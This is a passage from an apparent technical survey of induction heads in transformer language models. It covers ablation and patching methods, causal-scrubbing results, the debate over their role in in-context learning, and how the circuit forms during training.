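$$\frac{\big\lVert W_{QK}^{(1)} \big(W_{OV}^{(0)}\big)^{\mathsf T}\big\rVert_F}{\big\lVert W_{QK}^{(1)}\big\rVert_F \, \big\lVert W_{OV}^{(0)}\big\rVert_F}$$

minus the value expected for random matrices. Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. But this measure ignores signs. A large product could have had mostly negative eigenvalues, and nothing in the selection required the OV eigenvalues to be positive either.

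### Ablation and activation patching

Eigenvalues describe what a head would do if it attended to a token. To find out whether the model relies on the head, researchers ablate it by removing its output, then measure how much worse the predictions become. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes three ways to do this. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over the training data, and resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input.

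The choice matters because if a head never writes a zero vector in normal use, zeroing it gives later layers an input they did not meet in training, and the damage may come from that input instead of the missing information. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that a drop in performance is not enough to support a causal claim. Researchers also need to check exactly what they have zeroed, use a measure that can still rise or fall, and compare the results with matched control heads on data they did not use to pick the head. Bajaj and colleagues, for instance, compared removing induction heads with removing random heads from outside the 300 highest-scoring ones.

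Ablation can also remove a kind of path instead of a head. Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model with its attention patterns frozen. They saved each head's output but added zeros to the residual stream in its place, which left only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. In the next run, they added the saved outputs instead of the newly computed ones. This brought in paths through one head, and a further run brought in paths through two. The differences in loss between runs showed that paths through two heads contributed little, so V-composition was unimportant in this model. The experiment doesn't measure K-composition, because the frozen patterns already include its effects.

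Activation patching is more selective than ablation. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the prediction changes. Some papers call this method causal tracing or an interchange intervention (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024).

An ordinary patch to a first-layer head affects every later component that reads the head's output. An induction head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value, and the theory includes a different claim about each. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised path patching, which can test these claims separately. It gives the query, key and value their own copies of the input, so one can change the query's input without changing the value's.

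### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once by replacing activations with others that are equivalent under the explanation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If this is all it does, replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on another should leave the output unchanged. If a component is irrelevant under the explanation, the replacement activation can come from any input, and scrubbing amounts to resampling ablation.

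An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses two explanations that causal scrubbing cannot tell apart because they have the same inputs and outputs, though the steps in between differ. The test is still demanding. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) did not fully pass it, even though the models were built to be easy to interpret, so the paper used mean ablation instead.

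### How much of the loss does the simple account recover?

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, applied causal scrubbing to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. As in the models of Elhage and colleagues, positional information was added only to the queries and keys. The researchers identified L0H0 as the previous-token head and L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads from their attention patterns. They measured the loss only on predictions that follow tokens for which induction tends to predict better than word-pair statistics.

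The researchers first gave the two induction heads input from an unrelated text, while the rest of the model received the correct text. The loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213, and they took this increase of 0.053 as the heads' contribution. They then scored each hypothesis by how much of that contribution was recovered when the heads received only the information that is relevant under that hypothesis. They tested the query, key and value separately and then together.

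| Information from the right text | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: token embeddings and the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads' versions of the same tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Previous-token head and three same-token heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
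| Same-token heads reduced to attending to their own position | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Some exceptions in the previous-token head restored | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account, the two-head circuit of the worked example, recovered only 35% of the loss. In every row, the result for all three inputs together is close to the product of the results for each input separately (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36), so moderate errors in each input compound into a large one.

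The query was the weakest part, though it looks the simplest. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, and so write a transformed copy of the current token into the stream. The induction heads had apparently learned to read these copies as well as the original embedding. Including the copies in the query, and the corresponding copies of the previous token in the key, raised the total to 62%. The first-layer heads' attention weights still came from the unrelated text, so this gain did not depend on those heads reacting to the context.

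The next addition let the query and key use information from the current token and the two before it, which fits the idea that an induction head responds more strongly when several tokens in a row match. This raised the total to 76%.

Part of the remaining gap came from the test itself. Three first-layer heads, L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5, often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At " Democratic", for example, L0H2 attended to all the other occurrences of " Democratic". In the first layer, every copy has the same embedding, so attending to the copies produces the same output as attending to the current token. Attention weights taken from an unrelated text fall on the wrong positions and destroy this effect. When the researchers left these heads and the previous-token head intact, the total reached 91%, but the hypothesis became much vaguer. They then made the three heads attend only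 to the current position. The total was still 86%, so it hardly matters which copy these heads attend to.

The last hypothesis accounted for irregularities in the previous-token head. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head skips from "ve" back to "I". It also behaves differently after "a" and "an", and at "to" and full stops. The researchers used a short list of rules for such cases to sort positions into typical and atypical, then replaced the head's attention at each position with its attention at another position of the same type. This form of causal scrubbing tests a real claim of equivalence, that the head's attention is interchangeable within each type. It recovered 89% of the loss, even though the rules were crude.

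### A stricter measure

These percentages depend on the choice of tokens and on averaging the loss. If an altered model does worse by 0.5 on one token and better by 0.5 on another, its average loss is unchanged, although both predictions have changed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, avoided this by taking the absolute change in loss at each token, and they included every token in ordinary web text. Their model has the same design and the same three heads in the same roles. They report

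$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change under the hypothesis}}{\text{average change with no paths through the induction heads}}$$

On this scale, the simple account explains 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding the transformed copies from other first-layer heads raises this to 48.6%, and adding a match over three tokens raises it to 55.2%. The improvements come in the same order as in the scrubbing experiments, but more remains unexplained.

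To find out why, the researchers looked at individual tokens in an article about the musician Jon Batiste. Their altered model did worse at predicting names such as "Newport" and "Bat" when these had already appeared, even if the preceding token didn't match the one before the earlier appearance. They concluded that L1H5 also does "parroting", their term for attending to and copying earlier tokens that tend to recur in general. The three-token account left 24% of the baseline change unexplained on tokens where induction helps (0.219 of 0.907), and 54% on tokens where any copying from earlier in the text helps (0.777 of 1.444). When they also let L1H5's keys use the identity of the attended token, the proportion explained on the full dataset rose to 73.5%.

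Induction hurts the model's prediction at one point in the same article. After "Newport Folk", the original model predicts "Folk" again at the next "Newport", but the text continues with "Jazz". The altered model does better here because it is worse at induction. Averaging the loss would count this as a success for the hypothesis, whereas the absolute measure counts it as an error.

Even a perfect result would show only that the listed paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the problem to a majority vote among identical components. If there are five components and three are enough to decide the outcome, an account that lists only three would score perfectly despite omitting the other two.

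### Matching more than one token

The induction head in Redwood's model matches three tokens. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, an undated post on Eoin Farrell's personal research page, tests how far back an induction head can match, using a two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research. L1H6 is again the induction head in this model, but the previous-token head is L0H3. L0H0, which was the previous-token head in Redwood's model, here spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens, with a peak two tokens back.

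The test uses sequences such as [A][X][B] … [C][X][D] … [A][X]. X has come before both B and D, so the model can rank B above D only if it also uses the A before the current X. Farrell made the test harder by adding more tokens between A and B, and the same ones between C and D. Length is the total number of tokens from A to B, and each result is an average over 1,000 random sequences.

| Length | Probability of B | Probability of D | Logit of B minus logit of D |
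|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

The model gives the right token, B, a higher probability than D up to length 5, though only slightly higher at length 5. B's probability falls fairly little across all lengths, while D's rises until the two are about equal. At length 6, the model still locates both earlier copies of the repeated tokens but no longer distinguishes the one that followed A. This is consistent with how far back L0H0 attends. For the key at B to include A at length 6, a first-layer head would have to carry information over five positions, and L0H0 attends only weakly at that distance.

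Farrell used activation patching to find which heads matter at each length. He changed the last A in the prompt to C, which made D the right answer. He then restored one head's original activation at a time and measured how much of the preference for B returned. L1H6 mattered a lot at every length. In the first layer, L0H3 and L0H0 both mattered at length 3, but at lengths 4 and 5 L0H0 mattered most and L0H3 mattered less. At length 3, A is directly before the current token, so the previous-token head can supply it to the query, but at greater lengths A is too far back for that head to reach.

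This experiment tests only the query side. The two prompts are identical up to the last A, so the keys at B and D are the same in both, and patching cannot show which heads wrote them. Farrell's proposal that L0H0 also supplies A to the key at B is reasonable, but testing it requires a different experiment, such as changing the first A.

If L0H0 writes a blur of tokens, it may lose their order. In another test, the sequence ended in X2 A X1. Earlier, B had followed A X2 X1, and X2 had followed C X1. The model strongly preferred B, by 5.61 logits, even though A and X2 had appeared in the opposite order before B. Farrell treats this as a hint that order matters little to the head, not as proof.

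In the worked example, removing BOS made the induction head split its attention between A and B. The trained model does much worse without BOS. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports that when A returns, B gets an average probability of 0.055 if [A][B] came right after BOS, but only about 0.000007 if the text started with A and had no BOS. The model was probably never trained on text without BOS, so learning to handle such text would not have lowered its training loss.

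When A has occurred twice with different successors, the trained head divides its attention between them, as in the worked example. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* finds that the two successors get roughly equal probabilities when both are far back, but the later one gets a higher probability when it is close to the current token. This bias persists without position embeddings. The post suggests that the cause is that many first-layer heads average over all earlier tokens, and averaging more unrelated vectors gives a shorter vector.

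### How far two heads describe the model

The two-head account is right about the direction in which information moves. The value comes almost entirely from the attended token, and the key depends mainly on the token before it. But the account is far from a complete description of a trained two-layer model. It recovers 35% of the loss on favourable tokens and explains 28% of the effect under the stricter measure. Most of the shortfall comes from the induction head's query and key, which combine the original embeddings, transformed copies from several first-layer heads, and a blurred record of the last few tokens.

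Models also often have more than one induction head. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, Singh et al. (2024) trained models on synthetic data and found that they formed several induction heads whose effects add up. Removing one head may therefore understate how much a model relies on induction. A drop after removing L1H5 may also partly reflect the loss of parroting.

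## Why have induction heads become a standard object of study?

The induction circuit is a natural first example of a circuit because it is small enough to analyze by hand but still involves two heads working together. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it as its case study.

On a repeated random sequence, researchers also know in advance which position an induction head should attend to and which token the model should predict. A method for finding circuits that misses the induction heads is therefore probably faulty. Finding them is weaker evidence that a method works, because it could find the textbook circuit and still miss much of what the trained heads respond to.

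The heads also appear in very different models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured the best induction score in each of eight small open models and found values from 0.869 to 0.978, where chance gives about 0.011. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found similar scores in models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one, also have a version of these heads. According to *Induction in Both Directions*, some first-layer heads in these models copy information from the token before and others from the token after. Second-layer heads then use this information to find the matching place in the earlier copy.

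Induction heads are well known mostly because Olsson and colleagues proposed that they might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large language models.

### What Olsson and colleagues measured

"In-context learning" has two meanings, and much of the later dispute comes from the difference between them. It often means few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the model should continue with "Lima". Olsson and colleagues used a broader meaning, that a model predicts tokens better when it has more text to go on. They compared the average loss at the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference:

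$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, which changes only the sign. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference started below 0.15, rose to about 0.4 between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens, and then stayed about the same. A difference of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct token is typically $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The researchers were surprised that small and large models ended up at about the same value. For large models, the whole change took place in the first 1 or 2% of training.

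Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve had a visible bump there, the only place where it did not flatten out steadily. Since the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, a visible bump means that many predictions changed at once. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Individual predictions changed as induction would suggest. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

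### Six lines of evidence

This coincidence in time was the first of six arguments. The second was the experiment with smeared keys, which produced the improvement in one-layer models and made it come earlier in deeper ones. The third came from removing heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, induction heads seemed to account for almost all of the token-loss difference.

The other three arguments are less direct. Some heads that copy exact sequences also seem to match tokens that are only similar, such as a word and its translation. The mechanism known from small models could plausibly be adapted to do this. Finally, many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism stays the same.

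Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, and the grades are more cautious than many later summaries of the paper:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

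The researchers had no ablations for their largest models and only 15 training snapshots for some models, so two changes could seem to coincide when they did not. They also suggested that both changes might have a common cause. The model may learn at this point how to combine heads from different layers in general, and induction may be just one of several abilities that result.

The flat curve after the transition is also only weak evidence that the mechanism stays the same. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and a gap of 0.4 is probably harder to maintain when the starting loss is lower, so other mechanisms may account for a growing share of the gap.

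### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in larger models and tested few-shot learning directly. They used Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by induction score and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

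In one task, the model had to distinguish sequences such as "X H X H" from random letters. In another, it had to distinguish fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs. The labels were meaningless words such as "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could learn what they meant only from the examples. The table shows accuracy in percent, with 10 examples for tasks with two labels and 20 for tasks with four. Guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

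| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
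| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B lowered its score on repeated letters by 31.6 points. The effect was much smaller on word pairs with two labels, where the model was almost perfect to begin with.

In a second experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On repeated letters, blocking this attention in 3% of the heads reduced Llama-3-8B's score to 58.7%, close to the 51.5% it scored with those heads removed. InternLM2-20B's score dropped to 61.2%, lower than the 72.5% it scored with the heads removed. This links the damage to the attention pattern rather than to another function of those heads.

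The experiments also included ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples in the prompt improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B had to distinguish subjective from objective sentences, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this gain by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads cut the gain by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On a hate-speech task, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones in Llama-3-8B.

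*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found an even larger effect on synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance, and a model with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Removing an equal number of other heads made little difference.

These results show that some tasks depend on heads with high induction scores, but they don't rule out a role for other components, as Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the best induction head significantly reduced copying in three models, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward layer next to the head often reduced copying as much or more. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the feed-forward layer and by 1.41 without the head.

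### The case for function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt argue that a different kind of head, the function-vector head, is responsible for most few-shot learning. These heads write function vectors, each of which represents a task, such as "give the capital". Adding a function vector to a hidden state can make a model perform the task without any useful examples.

To find these heads, researchers first average a head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "France" might be paired with "Tokyo" and the examples no longer show what the task is. Finally, they put the head's average output back into the model as it processes the shuffled prompt. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

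Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models. The top 2% of each kind did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. The scores are still correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads. Researchers who remove heads by induction score alone may therefore also remove some function-vector heads and attribute the resulting damage to induction.

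To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads hurt accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

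The token-loss difference gave nearly the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although less clearly as models grew. Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt can therefore both be right about what they measured. Their findings are harder to reconcile for models below 160 million parameters. In those models, removing either kind of head did not change the token-loss difference significantly more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues report strong causal evidence from small models.

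Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, so part of the effect they measured may come from heads that do both jobs. Their attention-blocking experiment doesn't settle this, because it also kept the heads from attending to earlier labels, which a head may need to identify the task. Their tasks also favor copying, because the correct label always appears in the examples. A head can directly help by attending to that label and raising its logit. Copying helps less when the answer is not in the prompt.

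Even if induction heads do little for few-shot learning in a finished model, they might be a necessary step towards it. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with published snapshots from training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later fell. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculate that induction gives a head a starting point for learning the more complex function, but this does not explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were always low. They suggest testing the idea by removing induction heads during training.

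### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its loss on tokens that induction could have predicted. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred, the loss on "Dursley" after a later "Mrs" does not count. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens. They call the method HAPAX, from the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

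They then tested the model on 34 few-shot tasks that require it to produce an answer instead of copying one. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance. A second version of the test therefore left out examples with the same answer as the question.

| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at copying repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
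| Heads with an induction score that ever exceeds 0.8, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model copied far less than the ordinary model but did about as well on the tasks, and better when the answer was absent from the examples. The ordinary model had partly relied on copying. On three tasks with whole sentences, its average accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the answer no longer appeared in the examples. Both models learned the tasks at about the same time, although the HAPAX model never went through the sudden transition. It also developed function-vector heads.

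Training on fewer tokens does not explain the loss of copying. A model that ignored the same number of tokens at random copied with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000, almost the same as the ordinary model's.

Şahin and colleagues also re-examined the token-loss difference. It jumped in the ordinary model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, and got worse in the HAPAX model. When they calculated it only at positions where copying could not supply the right token, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden improvement that made induction heads famous thus seems to be mostly better copying.

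The experiment weakens the idea that few-shot learning depends on the induction transition, but it doesn't show that a model could do without induction heads. At the end of training, accuracy at copying random tokens was 66% lower than in the ordinary model, and some heads still attended to the right places. A stricter version, which also ignored repeats of similar tokens, reduced copying by 89%. That model did worse than the ordinary one on most tasks in the standard test. When the answer was kept out of the examples, the two models differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the stricter version did better on 16 of them. Absolute accuracy was low throughout, with only 4 to 6% on translation, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind. Results might differ for larger models or harder tasks.

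*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* suggests that heads which copy whole words or concepts may matter more broadly for in-context learning than heads which copy single tokens. The disagreement over whether induction explains few-shot learning is then partly about definition, because the answer depends on how inexact a match can be and still count as induction.

### Why the circuit forms suddenly

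The induction circuit is a convenient case for studying how mechanisms form, however much it contributes to few-shot learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyzes a model that is given $N$ item-label pairs, followed by one of the items, and has to output that item's label. The model has two attention layers with one head each and a final linear layer. Each head's output goes into separate dimensions of the hidden state, much like the slots in the worked example.

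If the vectors have $D$ dimensions, this model has $28D^2$ weights. The paper proves that they can change in only 19 independent ways during training, whatever the size of $D$. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. In experiments, only three of the 19 quantities grew large:

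- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, like a previous-token head.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that followed its earlier copy, like the QK circuit of an induction head.
- $\gamma$ turns the label that the second head retrieves into the output.

When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the model learned in nearly the same way and slightly faster.

The paper also proves that the three emerge in reverse order, with $\gamma$ first and $\alpha$ last. At the start, both heads spread their attention evenly, so the second head returns an average of everything in the context, and the right label makes up roughly $1/N$ of that average. Outputting this average is slightly better than outputting nothing, so $\gamma$ grows first, in time proportional to $N$.

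The first head is also averaging, so each label's position contains a faint trace of its item. This gives $\beta$ something to match, but the signal is even weaker, with a gradient proportional to $1/N^2$, so learning takes time proportional to $N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, a sharper previous-token head greatly improves the output, and $\alpha$ grows quickly. This produces a long wait followed by a rapid change, and doubling the number of pairs makes the wait about four times as long.

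The proof of this timing also assumes that only the three quantities change, that all the vectors are at right angles to one another, and that the question is always about the last pair. Real models may follow a different order, because a previous-token head has other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues tested how such a head affects the rest of the circuit. They took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which contained previous-token information, and put it into the same model before any training. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The later heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of training, so their random starting weights may already have favored them slightly.

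### A test that only retrieval can solve

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task with nothing to memorize, so that a model can solve it only by searching the context. Each context consists of $T$ random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$. The task picks one hidden position $t_0$ at random, and the query and the target are

$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

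where $C$ and $W$ are fixed matrices and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The query resembles just one vector in the context, and the model must output a version of the vector after it. This is induction with similarity in place of identity.

Transformers solved the task with a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one. Their loss stayed flat, dropped suddenly, then levelled off. The attention scores of both heads rose to nearly 1 at the moment of the drop. Gonon and colleagues saw the same in models with 2 to 32 layers whenever training succeeded. So the sudden transition does not require natural language or a vocabulary.

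The researchers tested whether the heads had learned something general by freezing them and retraining only the input and output layers to classify handwritten characters from a few examples. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a new model needed. Recurrent networks and several newer alternatives to attention had much higher losses on the task than transformers of the same size, even with 30 times as many training steps.

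Gonon and colleagues also studied how matching becomes sharp during training. They fixed a perfect previous-token head and trained only the induction head's QK matrix. For each wrong position, the margin is the right match's score minus the wrong position's score. They proved that if the loss goes to zero and certain technical conditions hold, the matrix keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and its direction approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a matrix of that size. Softmax therefore ends up putting nearly all the weight on the right match. In some experiments, the direction came close to the predicted one but did not reach it.

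### Tracing the heads to training texts

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training texts produce an induction head. Their method estimates how much a training text $z$ affects a measure $f$ of the head's behavior, such as its induction score:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

$L(z)$ is the model's loss on the text $z$. Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's weights only, and $H$ is a matrix that accounts for the curvature of the loss. Training on $z$ moves the weights in the direction that lowers $L(z)$, so the estimate is high if the same movement increases $f$.

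Chen and colleagues tested these estimates by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Ignoring the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads. Showing the models these texts again made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random texts had no such effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, program code, and meaningless strings that repeat the same few letters.

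No small set of texts is essential, however. The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total estimated influence, but models trained without them eventually reached similar induction scores. Scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts. This fits the HAPAX experiment, where researchers had to remove every exact repeat from the loss to keep most of the heads from forming.

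Chen and colleagues also report that in-context learning improved when they changed the training data to strengthen induction heads, and got worse when they changed it to weaken them. They regard this as direct causal evidence for the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues. It is causal evidence that the texts affect in-context learning, but repetitive texts could improve it in ways other than strengthening these heads. Chen and colleagues also used small models, and in the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads still mattered about as much as function-vector heads. The result therefore does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's findings in larger models.

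### Induction heads as a measuring tool

Because induction heads are easy to find and remove, researchers also use them to investigate other behavior. Bajaj and colleagues, for example, ablated them to study the order in which models recall earlier tokens. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts induction heads in models with a separate component for copying. If induction heads form because copying is useful, these models should need fewer of them. At 1.7 billion parameters, models with the component copied random sequences better than standard models and had far fewer heads with an induction score above 0.3.

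## How can an attention score be divided by the source of the information?

A second-layer head computes each score from two hidden states, and each of these is a sum of vectors that earlier components wrote. In a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, the hidden state that the second layer receives at position $i$ is

$$x_i = e_i + p_i + o_i^{0} + o_i^{1} + \dots + o_i^{7}$$

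Here $e_i$ is the token embedding, $p_i$ the position embedding and $o_i^h$ the output of first-layer head $h$. This decomposition, the source split, is exact because the hidden state is the sum of these ten vectors.

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the query state when the key state stays fixed, and the other way round. A score between two sums is therefore a sum of scores between their parts, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ multiplies out to four products. With $x_i^{(a)}$ for one of the ten parts at position $i$,

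$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \frac{x_i^{(a)} \, W_{QK} \, \big(x_j^{(b)}\big)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Each term is a score component, the contribution to the score from pairing one part of the query state with one part of the key state. Ten parts on each side give 100 components.

Plotting one component for every pair of positions, with queries as rows and keys as columns, gives a map the same shape as the attention grid. The map shows where in the text that pair of parts matters, and the 100 maps add up, cell by cell, to the head's scores. The 100 numbers for a single query and key can also be arranged in a 10-by-10 table to show which pairs of parts produced that score.

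Elhage and colleagues derived this expansion for their own two-layer models. Position is one of the parts, even though it never enters the residual stream in those models.

### The map for BOS A B C A

The worked example has one first-layer head, so each hidden state has three parts and there are nine maps. The induction head's query matrix reads only the token slot and its key matrix reads only the previous-token slot, so eight of the maps are zero everywhere. The remaining map pairs the token embedding on the query side with the previous-token head on the key side. Brackets mark cells that the causal mask hides.

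| Query | Key: BOS | Key: A | Key: B | Key: C | Key: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 5 | (5) | (0) | (0) | (0) |
| A | 0 | 0 | (5) | (0) | (0) |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | (5) | (0) |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (5) |
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The 5 in the last row is the induction match. The bracketed fives form a line because every token matches the position right after it, which the previous-token head has labelled with that token. Plots of the scores before masking show this line even for text that never repeats.

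A different circuit would produce large scores in a different map. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) lists which vectors serve as query, key and value in two induction head designs. In the pointer design, the map with the large scores would have the first-layer head on the query side and the position embedding on the key side. The induction heads in the two designs could still have identical attention patterns.

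The label on a map shows which component wrote the information, but not what the information is. For the imprecise previous-token head considered earlier, the last row of the map is 0, 1, 4, 0, 1. The 1s come from positions where the head partly copied the current token. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so one can divide each component further by the token it came from. Elhage and colleagues drew a map divided this way for an induction head in a larger model, shading each token by how much it raised the score from the query side or the key side.

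### Layer normalisation and biases

Layer normalisation complicates the split because it divides each hidden state by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the whole vector. After a run, one can divide every part by the recorded $\sigma_j$, and the components still add up to the recorded score. But $\sigma_j$ depends on all the parts, so if one part grew, every component without that part would shrink.

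Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, treat the standard deviation as a constant for this reason, and they describe their split as marginal rather than exact. They also drop all biases, arguing that a constant carries no information about the input. This omits an eleventh part on each side, made up of the query and key biases and the shift in layer normalisation. Softmax cancels this part on the key side, but on the query side it can, for example, make a head favour BOS whatever the current token is.

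*Induction in Both Directions* removes the problem from the model instead. It trains models with layer normalisation, replaces each standard deviation with a constant estimated from training data, and folds what is left into the neighbouring matrices. It then trains the models briefly to repair the damage. In the two-layer models, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 117.5 before these changes and 117.2 afterwards. However, the gain in log probability from repeating a sequence fell from 4.13 to 3.67, so the altered model is close to the original but not identical.

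### Reading the maps of a trained model

To make the maps, one runs the model on a repeated random sequence and saves the embeddings, the output of each first-layer head, and the standard deviations. Multiplying each part by the induction head's query or key matrix and taking dot products gives the components. These should add up to the model's score, so comparing the two can reveal mistakes in the code.

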